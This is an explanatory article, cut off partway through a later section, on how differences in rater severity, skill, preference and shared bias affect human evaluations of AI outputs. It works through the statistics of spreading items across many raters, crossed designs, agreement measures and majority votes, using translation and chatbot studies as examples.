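# Differences in rater skill and bias in human evaluation of AI outputs, and what spreading items across many raters does about them

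## How people rate AI outputs, and how raters differ

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a translation, a summary or a page of search results. Developers use the judgments to choose which version of a model to release. Researchers use them to compare rival models and to check whether automatic scoring methods are reliable. A person who judges the outputs is a rater, though many authors write annotator, evaluator, assessor or judge. An item is what the rater judges at one time, which may be one output or several outputs for the same input. A system is the model or product that produces the outputs.

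These evaluations vary widely in size. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters scored the same 100 pieces of AI writing. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 383 raters, 48 systems and 561,481 error marks in the 2026 human evaluation at WMT, the yearly machine translation contest. The busiest rater supplied 3.8 percent of the annotations.

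With three raters, one harsh or careless person can move every result. Spreading the items across many people should reduce each person's influence, but a large total number of raters can make an evaluation look better than it is. The 383 WMT raters worked in 23 separate campaigns, which is about 17 per campaign if nobody worked in more than one. How much spreading helps depends on how the raters differ and what the evaluation is for.

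### Scores, choices and marked errors

In the simplest format, the rater gives each output a number. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters scored every chatbot turn from 1 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched a reference reply. Other evaluations use a seven-point scale or a slider from 0 to 100. The evaluator averages the ratings of each item, then averages across items to get each system's score, and ranks the systems by score.

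Raters can use the same number to mean different things, so some scales include anchors, which are short descriptions of what a range of scores means. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides anchors for a translation scale. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means that the translation conveys nearly all the meaning and needs only light proofreading. In a small test, the anchors, a tutorial and a clearer interface together reduced the average gap between two raters' scores from 15.9 points to 13.4.

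A rater can instead choose the better of two outputs for the same input, with or without the option of a tie. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of chatbots, collects such votes. Evaluators usually summarize them as a win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. If a tie counts as half a win, a system with 60 wins, 10 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 65 percent. A system compared only with strong systems will look worse than it is, so evaluators either compare every pair of systems equally often or fit a statistical model that estimates each system's strength from the results of these comparisons. Zouhar and colleagues object that such a model's output is harder to interpret than a plain average.

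Raters asked to compare outputs may also have to make distinctions they do not see. In the pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, people struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, so the researchers settled for asking whether a reply was reasonable, yes or no.

In translation, raters often mark errors. The most detailed method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater highlights each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and grades it minor or major, and a formula converts the marks into penalty points. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, assigned 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for gibberish. A passage with one major error and two ordinary minor ones scores 7, and lower is better. Error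 Span Annotation (ESA), the method used at WMT in 2026, drops the error types. The rater marks minor and major errors and then gives a score from 0 to 100 directly.

### Five kinds of difference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. The chatbot gives a friendly, well-organised answer but gets the key point wrong, writing that water boils at a higher temperature there when it boils at a lower one. Several people then score the answer from 1 to 5.

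- Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than other raters; its opposite is leniency. A severe rater gives the pasta answer 3 where most people give 4, and takes a point off everything else too.
- Rater skill is how reliably a rater tells better output from worse. One rater knows the physics and spots the mistake, and another reads straight past it.
- A rater-by-system preference is a particular liking for one system's outputs, which remains after severity is out of the way. A rater who enjoys this chatbot's chatty tone adds a point to all its answers and nothing to a rival's.
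- Random inconsistency is variation within one person. The same rater gives the answer 4 before lunch and 3 after it.
- A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, so that averaging does not cancel it. Nearly everyone scores the answer too high because it reads so well.

Zouhar and colleagues included duplicate translations in their small test. Under standard ESA, a professional translator's two scores for the same translation differed by 5.9 points on average, while scores from two different translators differed by 15.9. So much of the disagreement depended on who was rating. The 5.9 figure probably understates raters' inconsistency a little, because the duplicates were in the same document and raters could look back at their earlier scores.

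Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make the same distinction between stable tendencies and momentary slips. Their example of a slip is a rater who accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it the next time. They also describe a source of error in the item itself. An ambiguous text can lead attentive raters to make the same mistake, and adding more raters of the same sort would not help.

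*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives evidence on rater skill by having highly skilled professional translators mark errors using a new process called RATE. Their marks covered 90 percent of the errors that WMT's own assessors had found, while the WMT assessors' marks covered only 21 percent of the translators'. This gap doesn't measure skill alone, because the two groups used different procedures and anyone who marks more text will cover more of another person's marks. Some of the extra errors may also be trivial, since the lowest grade on the RATE scale, as *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes it, is for "negligible or arguable" errors. But a separate round of ESA, the method the WMT assessors used, covered 52 percent of the RATE errors, so the method alone does not explain the 21 percent figure.

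Severity and skill are hard to tell apart. In a study by Song and colleagues, eight professional translators marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations. One marked far more than the rest, more than two standard deviations above the group's mean in one of the formats. The error count alone can't show whether that translator was harsh or the most observant of the eight. The researchers treated the translator as an outlier and dropped every segment (a passage of one or more sentences) that the translator had worked on, which cut the Chinese-to-English data from 377 segments to 220.

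### Chance, agreement and order

An average of a limited number of ratings would change somewhat if the ratings were collected again, and the standard error estimates by how much. If the ratings are independent of one another, the standard error is their standard deviation (the typical distance of a rating from the mean) divided by the square root of the number of ratings. A hundred ratings with a standard deviation of one point give a standard error of 0.1 points, and halving that takes four hundred ratings. But independence is a strong assumption. If one person supplied all hundred ratings, that person's severity affects every rating, and this formula makes the average look more certain than it is.

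A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between two systems at least as large as the one in the data if the systems were equally good. Researchers commonly treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Song and colleagues calculated their p-values by randomly shuffling the two systems' scores 10,000 times and taking the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

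In one of their English-to-German comparisons, MQM ranked the system ONLINE-A above ONLINE-Y (p = 0.029). When the same translators chose the better of two outputs, ONLINE-Y came out ahead (p = 0.258). Chance could easily produce the second result, so it does not really contradict the first. The first is not overwhelming evidence either, because the study ran thirty such tests. The shuffling also leaves the set of raters unchanged, so even a tiny p-value does not guarantee that other raters would find the same gap.

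Inter-rater agreement measures how far raters give the same judgments. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can look impressive for a poor reason. Imagine two raters who each accept 90 of 100 chatbot answers and reject 10. If they decided independently of each other, they would still coincide on about 82 percent of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

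κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two raters in fact agree on 86 percent, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree systematically.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so two rankings that differ by one swap of neighbours have a tau of (5 − 1) / 6, about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Researchers use it to measure ranking stability, which is how consistently an evaluation produces the same ranking when repeated with other raters or items. Zouhar and colleagues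 ranked systems using random subsets of their data and compared each result with the full ranking. Tau averaged 0.96 in the small test of standard ESA, with four systems, and about 0.80 in a larger campaign with ten. The subsets came from the same pool of raters as the full data, so this is a better test of how the amount of data affects the ranking than of how the choice of raters does.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two raters score three chatbots from 1 to 5, and someone later checks the answers for factual errors.

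| Chatbot | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both raters put A first and C last, so tau is 1. They never give the same score, so percentage agreement is zero and kappa is about −0.29. If the evaluation was supposed to measure accuracy, both have the order exactly backwards, and their perfect agreement on the order doesn't make it correct.

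*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) argues that agreement shows that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not whether the scheme measures the right thing. Tight deadlines can even raise agreement, because hurried raters rely on the same superficial cues. Experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and amplify a shared bias. Low agreement is also ambiguous, since it can reflect real differences of opinion about a subjective question.

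### Ranking systems and measuring one system

Rater 2's severity makes no difference to a company picking one of the three chatbots in the table, because it lowers all three scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. It does matter to a company that has already built chatbot C and will release it if it scores at least 3. That decision depends on the score itself, and C passes with Rater 1 but fails with Rater 2.

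*A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* (Jorgensen and Jak, 2026) distinguishes relative error, which affects comparisons between the things being measured, from absolute error, which affects the comparison of one score with a fixed threshold. Its example is teachers rating the academic climate of their schools. Teachers rate only their own school, so a teacher's general harshness affects how the schools rank. It would not if every teacher rated every school. The equivalent for AI is a crossed design, in which the same raters judge every system in the comparison.

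Unless each rater judges every system (crossing), differences in rater severity can create a false difference between systems or hide a real one. If Rater 1 judges only chatbot B and Rater 2, who is harsher, judges only chatbot A, both chatbots can score 4 even though each rater would have rated A higher. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) warn of the opposite error, in which two equally good models get different ratings because one rater is harsher.

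When raters choose between two outputs, their severity doesn't affect the result, because a rater who is harsh on both must still pick one. But a win rate doesn't show whether either output was good.

Crossing does not remove a rater-by-system preference. A rater who likes one chatbot's tone favours that chatbot over every rival, and only adding raters with other tastes can reduce the effect. Low-skilled raters who miss mistakes give good and bad answers similar scores, which makes the ranking less clear and inflates absolute scores. Random inconsistency averages out of both the ranking and the absolute scores as ratings accumulate. A shared bias distorts absolute scores however many people take part. It also distorts the ranking if it benefits one system more than another, for instance when raters overvalue long answers and one chatbot writes longer ones.

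Absolute measurement is more demanding than relative measurement. Absolute error includes all relative error plus the general effects of raters and items (*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*), so absolute reliability can never exceed relative reliability. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) computed both for nine benchmarks of AI agents and found that absolute reliability was lower on all nine. On several, it stayed near zero even as additional tasks made the ranking more dependable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which studies AI models that grade essays, concludes that when a score decides placement or whether someone passes, rater effects such as severity matter more for fairness than agreement about rank.

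*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) collected cases in which researchers repeated an earlier human evaluation of language systems. None of the repeats with comparable rankings reproduced the full order of systems, although the order did match on three individual criteria, such as one measure of how well readers understood the text. Different raters cannot be the only cause, because at least one repeat also changed the rating scale.

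## The arithmetic of one rater's influence on an average

Suppose people rate the answers of two chatbots, A and B, from 1 to 9. A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = system quality + item difficulty + rater severity + rater-by-system preference + noise

Suppose chatbot A deserves a 6 on average. A hard question lowers the rating by 0.5, a severe rater lowers it by another 0.8, the rater's liking for A's tone adds 0.3 and a good mood adds 1, so the rating is 6. The evaluator cares only about the score A deserves and hopes that the four effects average out. The good mood counts as noise, which covers a rater's random inconsistency and anything that fits nowhere else, such as a question that happens to suit one chatbot.

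### Severity and rater shares

If one rater supplies 200 of the 1,000 ratings of chatbot A, that rater's severity shifts A's average by a fifth of its size. The shift would be the same with 2,000 ratings out of 10,000, because it depends only on the rater's severity and share of the ratings.

To add up the effects of many raters, statisticians use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Multiplying a quantity by a fifth multiplies its variance by a twenty-fifth, and the variances of independent quantities add. So severity contributes this much to the variance of A's average:

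severity variance × sum of the squared rater shares

With four equally busy raters, the sum of squared shares is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and with R equally busy raters it is 1/R. When loads are unequal, one divided by the sum gives the effective number of raters, which is how many equally busy raters would produce the same variance. This number is at least one divided by the largest share. At WMT in 2026, the busiest rater supplied 3.8 percent of the annotations, so the effective number of raters was at least 26 for the contest as a whole, though each of the 23 campaigns had its own, smaller group.

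The evaluator then subtracts B's average from A's to get the gap between the two chatbots. If different people rated the two chatbots, the averages have separate errors, and their variances add. If the same people rated both in the same proportions, each person's severity cancels out. The table shows how much each part contributes to the variance of the gap when each chatbot has n ratings, one per item, and an effective number of raters E.

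| Part of the rating | Different raters and different items | Same raters and same items (crossed) |
|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | 2 × difficulty variance / n | 0 |
| Severity | 2 × severity variance / E | 0 |
| Rater-by-system preference | 2 × preference variance / E | 2 × preference variance / E |
| Noise | 2 × noise variance / n | 2 × noise variance / n |

Many real designs fall between the two columns. A rater's severity shifts the gap between A's and B's averages in proportion to the difference between the rater's shares of their ratings. For example, someone who supplies 30 percent of A's ratings and 10 percent of B's shifts the gap by a fifth of their severity.

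Suppose severity has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each chatbot gets 1,000 ratings, leaving aside preferences and item difficulty for now. If one person rates all of A and another rates all of B, severity contributes √(2 × 0.8²), or 1.13 points, to the standard error of the gap. Noise contributes only √(2 × 1.5² / 1,000), or 0.07. If severity follows a bell curve, two equally good chatbots would end up more than a point apart in about 38 percent of such evaluations. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same two people would hardly change that percentage.

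With 50 separate raters for each chatbot, all equally busy, the severity part of the standard error falls to 0.16, a sevenfold improvement for the same number of ratings. But if 5 of the 50 do 80 percent of the work, each of the five has a share of 0.16 and each of the other 45 has a share of about 0.0044, so the squared shares add up to 0.129. The effective number of raters is then about 7.8, and the severity part rises to 0.41.

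### The same problem with survey interviewers

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem, because interviewers influence the answers they record. Zins and Burgard (2020), in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*, model each interviewer as shifting all of their respondents' answers by the same amount. The sum of squared workload shares also appears in the paper as the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

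Surveys usually express the damage as a design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of a simple random sample of the same size. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard formula for groups of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of answers per interviewer and ρ is the correlation between two answers that the same interviewer recorded. For raters, ρ is the severity variance divided by the sum of the severity and noise variances, which is 0.64 / 2.89, or 0.22, in the chatbot example. With 20 ratings per rater, the design effect is 5.2. Dividing the 1,000 ratings by 5.2 gives an effective sample size of 192, so the average is as precise as one from 192 ratings by 192 different people.

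| Raters for each chatbot | Effective number of raters | Severity part of the standard error | Whole standard error | Effective sample size of 1,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| 50, with 5 doing 80 percent | 7.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 34 |
| 50, equally busy | 50 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 192 |
| 1,000, one rating each | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1,000 |

*The anchoring method*, another work on interviewer effects, points out that an analysis that ignores this correlation gives standard errors that are too small. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 ratings in the first row as independent would report a standard error of 0.07 instead of 1.13. Zins and Burgard warn that if interviewers cause the extra variance, a survey planner who responds by enlarging the sample may waste money that would be better spent on extra interviewers or better training.

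Their model assumes random assignment, which is rare in real surveys. In three quarters of the countries that Zins and Burgard analysed from the European Social Survey, interviewers worked in an average of 1.256 regions or fewer. An interviewer's unusual results may therefore reflect the region rather than the interviewer. AI evaluations can have the same problem. If one rater gets all the medical questions, nobody can tell whether low scores come from a severe rater or from difficult questions.

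A severity spread of 0.8 points on a 1 to 9 scale is far too large for some trained raters, but other groups differ much more than they do. In a set of human essay scores that *LLM Judges as Raters* uses for comparison, the two raters of each set of essays differed in average severity by 0.7 to 1.0 percent of the score range, which would be less than a tenth of a point on the 1 to 9 scale. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how teams use generative AI in creative work, four raters gave average scores from 3.05 to 5.36 to the same 148 submissions. Four people give only a rough estimate of the spread, but it is clearly more than a tenth of a point.

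### Crossing, and the preferences it leaves

In *Too Late to Prune* every rater scored every submission, so these large differences in severity didn't matter for comparing teams, and adjusting the scores for severity left the team results unchanged. But Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that counts differences in average severity as disagreement, was close to zero. A reader who saw only the alpha would think the ratings useless. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found something similar in crowd ratings of chatbots that recommend products or films. When the analysis treated differences in severity as noise, the reliability of a single rater fell to zero on most of the qualities rated. The paper traced most of the apparent disagreement to some raters being consistently stricter.

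The four raters still differed under the crossed design. All four scored submissions from the study's early-search condition above those from its later-selection condition, but the gap ranged from 0.24 to 0.72 standard deviations across raters. One rater also saw little difference between work done with and without AI. The model's preference term represents this kind of disagreement.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a method for estimating all of these terms from data. It splits the variance of the scores into parts that belong to the things being measured, the raters, the items and their combinations, then uses those parts to predict how dependable the scores would be with more raters or more items. The analyst first has to decide whether the raters are the only people of interest or a sample from a larger pool. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring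 Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both raters and writing tasks as samples, because its conclusions are meant to hold beyond the ones in the study. The same reasoning applies to almost any comparison of AI systems, since the results are meant to apply to more people than the few who did the rating.

That choice can decide the result, as Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found in *Two Emojis of Difference* when they re-examined their own benchmark. Eight AI models had summarized sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each rated all eight models' emojis for the same 290 sentences on a 1 to 5 scale, giving 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis, which compares the differences between models with the leftover noise, gave strong evidence that the models differed (F = 18.62, where values near 1 mean no evidence of a difference).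 Sadab and Sakhawat then treated the three raters as a sample and compared the differences between models with the raters' disagreements about the models. F fell to 0.59. The first analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, and the second found none.

Their figures imply a preference standard deviation of about 0.26 points. With three raters, this contributes about 0.21 points to the standard error of the gap between any two models, while noise contributes about 0.04 after 870 ratings per model. The best and worst of the eight models were only 0.34 points apart.

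The ranking therefore depended on which raters were included. Leaving out one of the three raters changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, and Claude-3-Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. This seems to be partly because the raters felt differently about length. Each extra emoji raised one rater's score by about a third of a point and another's by less than a tenth, and had no clear effect on the third's.

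Sadab and Sakhawat summarize dependability with a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

G = system variance / (system variance + preference variance / raters + item-by-system variance / items + noise variance / (raters × items))

The preference variance is divided only by the number of raters. Adding sentences shrinks the last two terms but not this one, so with three raters the benchmark would not reach the conventional target of 0.8 however many sentences it used. It scored 0.336. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that it would take 27 raters to reach 0.8 and 70 to reach 0.9.

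Even 27 raters is probably too few, because that figure is right only if the eight models really differ in quality. Here the raters disagreed about the models more than the models differed, so the standard estimate of the true variance between the models is zero. By that estimate, no number of raters would be enough.

If the raters in the two-chatbot example also have preferences with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, three raters who each judge both chatbots give a standard error of 0.25, nearly all of it from preferences. Fifty separate raters for each chatbot give 0.18, even though differences in severity now affect the comparison. A large uncrossed group can therefore be more precise than a very small crossed one, but the small crossed group would be more precise if preferences were smaller or differences in severity were larger. Fifty raters who each judge both chatbots give 0.09,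 so combining crossing and spreading is better than either alone, if the budget allows. A later section compares ways of assigning the work in more detail, using tests on real ratings of translations.

### Raters with unequal skill

Now suppose raters differ in skill. For each item, a rater sees an answer from A and an answer from B and picks the one they think is better. A's answer is always better. The probability that a rater picks it varies across raters, with mean p and standard deviation s. Each rater judges m of the N items, and each item is judged once. The observed rate is the share of items on which the rater picked A.

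The variance of that rate has two sources. Even a rater of known skill will get a varying number of items right, like someone tossing a biased coin m times. The rater's skill also varies, depending on who turned up, and a change in skill affects all m items at once. Working through both for one rater gives a variance of m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × s² in the number of correct choices. There are N/m raters. Adding up their variances and dividing by N² gives

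variance of the observed rate = [p(1 − p) + (m − 1)s²] / N

Let p be 0.7, s be 0.1 and N be 1,000.

- If 1,000 people judge one item each, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.
- If ten people judge 100 items each, it is 3.5 points.
- If one person judges all 1,000, it is 10.1 points, which is almost entirely the uncertainty about how good that person is.

When each person judges only one item (m = 1), s drops out of the formula. A thousand people of unequal skill averaging 0.7 then give the same precision as a thousand people who all have a skill of 0.7. Differences in skill add variance only when someone judges more than one item. This is Kish's design effect again, with ρ equal to s² / [p(1 − p)], or about 0.05 in this example.

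The formula assumes that raters work independently, have equal loads and get their items at random. If loads are unequal, m becomes N times the sum of the squares of the raters' shares of the work. With 50 raters, the standard error would be 2.0 points if they split the work equally and 3.9 points if 5 of them did 80 percent of it.

Assuming that A is always better also makes skill look more important than it usually is. If A's answer is better on only 60 percent of items, a rater of skill 0.7 picks A 54 percent of the time and a rater of skill 0.8 picks A 56 percent of the time, so a ten-point difference in skill moves the win rate by two points. Differences in rater skill therefore matter less when the systems are close, but the effects of severity and preferences don't shrink in this way.

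Simulations with existing ratings show a similar effect of rater load. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many ratings a reliable comparison of two systems needs, with and without tracking who rated what. The comparison needed more ratings when separate groups of raters handled separate batches of items. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20.

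### Low average skill

Spreading items across many raters reduces the effect of which raters happened to take part, but it doesn't correct for a pool that is mediocre on average. In the 60 percent example, A's true lead over B is 20 points (60 to 40). Raters with a skill of 0.7 report 54 to 46, a lead of 8 points. Adding more raters like these would only make the 8-point estimate more precise.

In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1. On an item where A is better, the raters give the point to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, so A gains 2p − 1 over B on average. Where B is better, B gains the same amount over A. At p = 0.5 the average gap is zero, and below that the worse system scores higher on average. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives this factor for a closely related problem, comparing two programs that sort items into two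 classes when some answers in the answer key are wrong.

At p = 0.7, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.4, so an evaluation with these raters needs roughly six times as many items as one with perfect raters to detect the same difference. Raising average skill from 0.7 to 0.8 helps more than doubling the number of items. An evaluator who knows p, perhaps from test items with known answers, can estimate the true gap by dividing the observed gap by 2p − 1, but this increases the standard error in the same proportion.

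It also works only if raters are as skilled on items where system A is better as on items where system B is better. Suppose A is better on 60 percent of items, but its advantages are subtle and raters spot them only 60 percent of the time, while B's advantages are obvious and raters spot them 90 percent of the time. A then wins 40 percent of the votes, and B, the worse system, finishes 20 points ahead. Dorner and Hardt have to rule out this pattern to prove that the better system will probably win.

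Spreading can even lower the average skill, because people need time to learn a task. *More, better or different?* (Arrhenius and Markström, 2024) compares one person who spends a whole time budget preparing for a decision with three people who each get a third of it. In the simplest case, skill starts at 0.5 and rises steadily with time. If the full budget takes one person to 0.8, the three reach only 0.6 each, and their majority is right 65 percent of the time. The three do better throughout only if they learn more than three times as fast as the single person. A committee decision differs from an evaluation with a thousand items, where a single rater is risky for the reasons above. But an evaluator who replaces ten trained raters with 500 untrained ones should expect p to fall, and that loss may outweigh the gain from spreading.

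### Errors that raters share

The calculations so far also assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose K raters score the same answer, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / K]

Only the second term shrinks as the number of raters grows, so the variance can never fall below rσ². If each rater's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the correlation between raters' errors is 0.2, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.90 points with five raters and 0.70 with 50, and it approaches 0.67 as more are added.

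Averaging K raters whose errors have correlation r is as precise as averaging K / [1 + (K − 1)r] independent raters, which levels off at 1/r as K grows. This differs from the effective number of raters, which depends only on how evenly the work is divided. Fifty raters who each do the same amount of work have an effective number of 50, even if they all make the same mistakes.

The clearest recent measurements come from panels of AI models acting as judges, since it's cheap to have many models judge the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten models choosing between two answers at a time, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models, and *SynthAVE* (2026), on labels for online shopping, used 21.

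| Panel | AI judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges' scores on three datasets, which would put the ceiling at the equivalent of two independent judges or fewer. In the panel of nine, all the judges were wrong together on 51 items (5.1 percent), while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

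People may well be less alike than AI models, many of which have similar training, so these correlations are not estimates for human raters. But the arithmetic is the same for both, and the remedy in both cases is to find judges who make different mistakes. In SynthAVE, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families.

Errors that all raters share tend to cancel over hundreds of questions if their direction varies from one question to the next. For example, raters might all overrate an answer about the boiling point of water and all underrate an answer to a different question. The floor applies to each item's score, and more items reduce its effect on the system's score. But a shared liking for long answers favours a long-winded chatbot on every question, so neither more raters nor more items will help. Experiments described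 later, in which raters' expectations shifted their scores, give evidence of such a bias.

### Several raters on the same item

An evaluator with money for 3,000 judgments could have 3,000 items judged once, or 1,000 items judged three times and take the majority view on each. The mathematics of majority votes goes back to the French philosopher Condorcet, whose jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each member independently has the same probability of being right, and that probability is greater than one half, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

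For an odd number of voters n, the majority is right with probability

P(n, p) = sum, for i from (n + 1)/2 to n, of [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

If each of three raters is independently right with probability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With five raters, that rises to 0.837.

These gains require three and five times as many judgments. With a budget of 300 judgments in the 60 percent example, majorities of three on 100 items shrink A's true lead of 20 points to about 11, while single judgments on 300 items shrink it to 8. But the larger number of items reduces the standard error of the lead from about 10 points to 6. By a normal approximation, counting a tie as half, single judgments rank A first about 92 percent of the time and majorities of three about 87 percent.

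Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, comparing two classifiers works better with one label on each of many items than with a majority vote on fewer items. The case of three raters shows part of the reason. Tripling the number of items improves the ratio of gap to standard error by √3, or 1.73, while a majority of three can't increase the observed gap by more than a factor of 1.5. They also calculated the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of skill, accuracy and budget, and single labels consistently did better. However, their model draws a new rater for every label. If only ten people are available, adding items won't reduce the effect of their severity or preferences.

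Arrhenius and Markström review proofs that the jury theorem can hold even when voters differ in skill. The majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows if the voters' average skill stays above one half by a fixed amount. For a given average, an unequal group is at least as accurate as an equal one. Three people with skills of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 reach the right majority decision 80 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for three people at 0.7. The unequal group does better because it has a stronger member, not because variety in skill is good in itself. In the extreme case of skills of 1, 1 and 0.1, the two perfect members outvote the third whenever the third is wrong.

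Adding weaker raters to a good one can lower accuracy. One rater with a skill of 0.9 is right 90 percent of the time, but if two raters with skills of 0.6 join, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that accuracy can fall at first when a group adds much less competent members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that this depends on knowing who the good raters are. If the evaluator draws the whole panel at random from a pool, the members of a larger panel aren't systematically less skilled. The majority of three random raters from a pool with an average skill of 0.7 is right 78.4 percent of the time, however much skill varies within the pool.

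Shared difficulty is a bigger problem. The 0.784 figure is based on the assumption that every item is equally hard, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes a second rater's mistake no more likely. In practice, some items are so hard that nearly everyone gets them wrong. The table shows three sets of items on which a single rater is right 70 percent of the time.

| Raters per item | Every item: skill 0.7 | Five items in six: skill 0.8; one in six: skill 0.2 | 70 percent of items: always right; 30 percent: always wrong |
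|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.700 |

In the middle case, a larger panel gets better at the easy items and worse at the misleading ones, which most people get wrong, so its overall accuracy levels off at the fraction of items that are easy. In the last case, the extra raters only repeat the first rater's answers.

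Keeping raters apart doesn't make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they see the same evidence and bring the same assumptions to it. Two raters who have never met can both accept the same confident, well-written mistake. Raters may well err independently if each item is considered separately, but then the assumption that they are right more than half the time fails on the misleading items. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even a huge group does only as well as the available evidence allows.

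A theorem by Krishna Ladha gives a minimum accuracy for majorities when votes are correlated, but it's often too weak to be useful. The errors in the middle case have a correlation of about 0.24. For a very large panel with that correlation, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of only 0.44, while the true accuracy is 0.83. The average correlation alone doesn't determine how well a majority will do.

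Dorner and Hardt still see reason to have several people rate the same item when new items are expensive, or when the evaluator needs a system's actual accuracy and not just its rank. They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small sample before the main evaluation. The evaluator can then check whether raters disagree because the instructions are unclear, and change the instructions or the raters if they do.

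## Crowd workers and professionals judging the same translations and stories

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The Microsoft team hired bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to score single sentences from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 69.0 and a new professional translation 68.5. The team defined human parity as a machine's scores not differing significantly from a human translator's. Worse raters make parity easier to reach under this definition, because they miss mistakes and so find fewer differences.

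The evaluation was careful in other respects. Each round had 15 workers with equal loads, three scores for each item, and scores for every competing translation of each sentence. The team rescaled each worker's scores to remove differences in severity and excluded workers who overlooked deliberately damaged translations. It also ran one round three times to see how much the results depended on the raters. Nearly the same workers took part each time, so the repeats tested whether these workers were consistent but couldn't show whether more skilled people would have agreed with them.

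### Professional translators and whole documents

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018), two professional translators and three language-technology researchers judged the same translations. The researchers knew both languages but had no translation qualifications. All five raters saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences around it and ranked three English versions: a professional translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. A statistical model turned the rankings into a strength score for each of the three sources.

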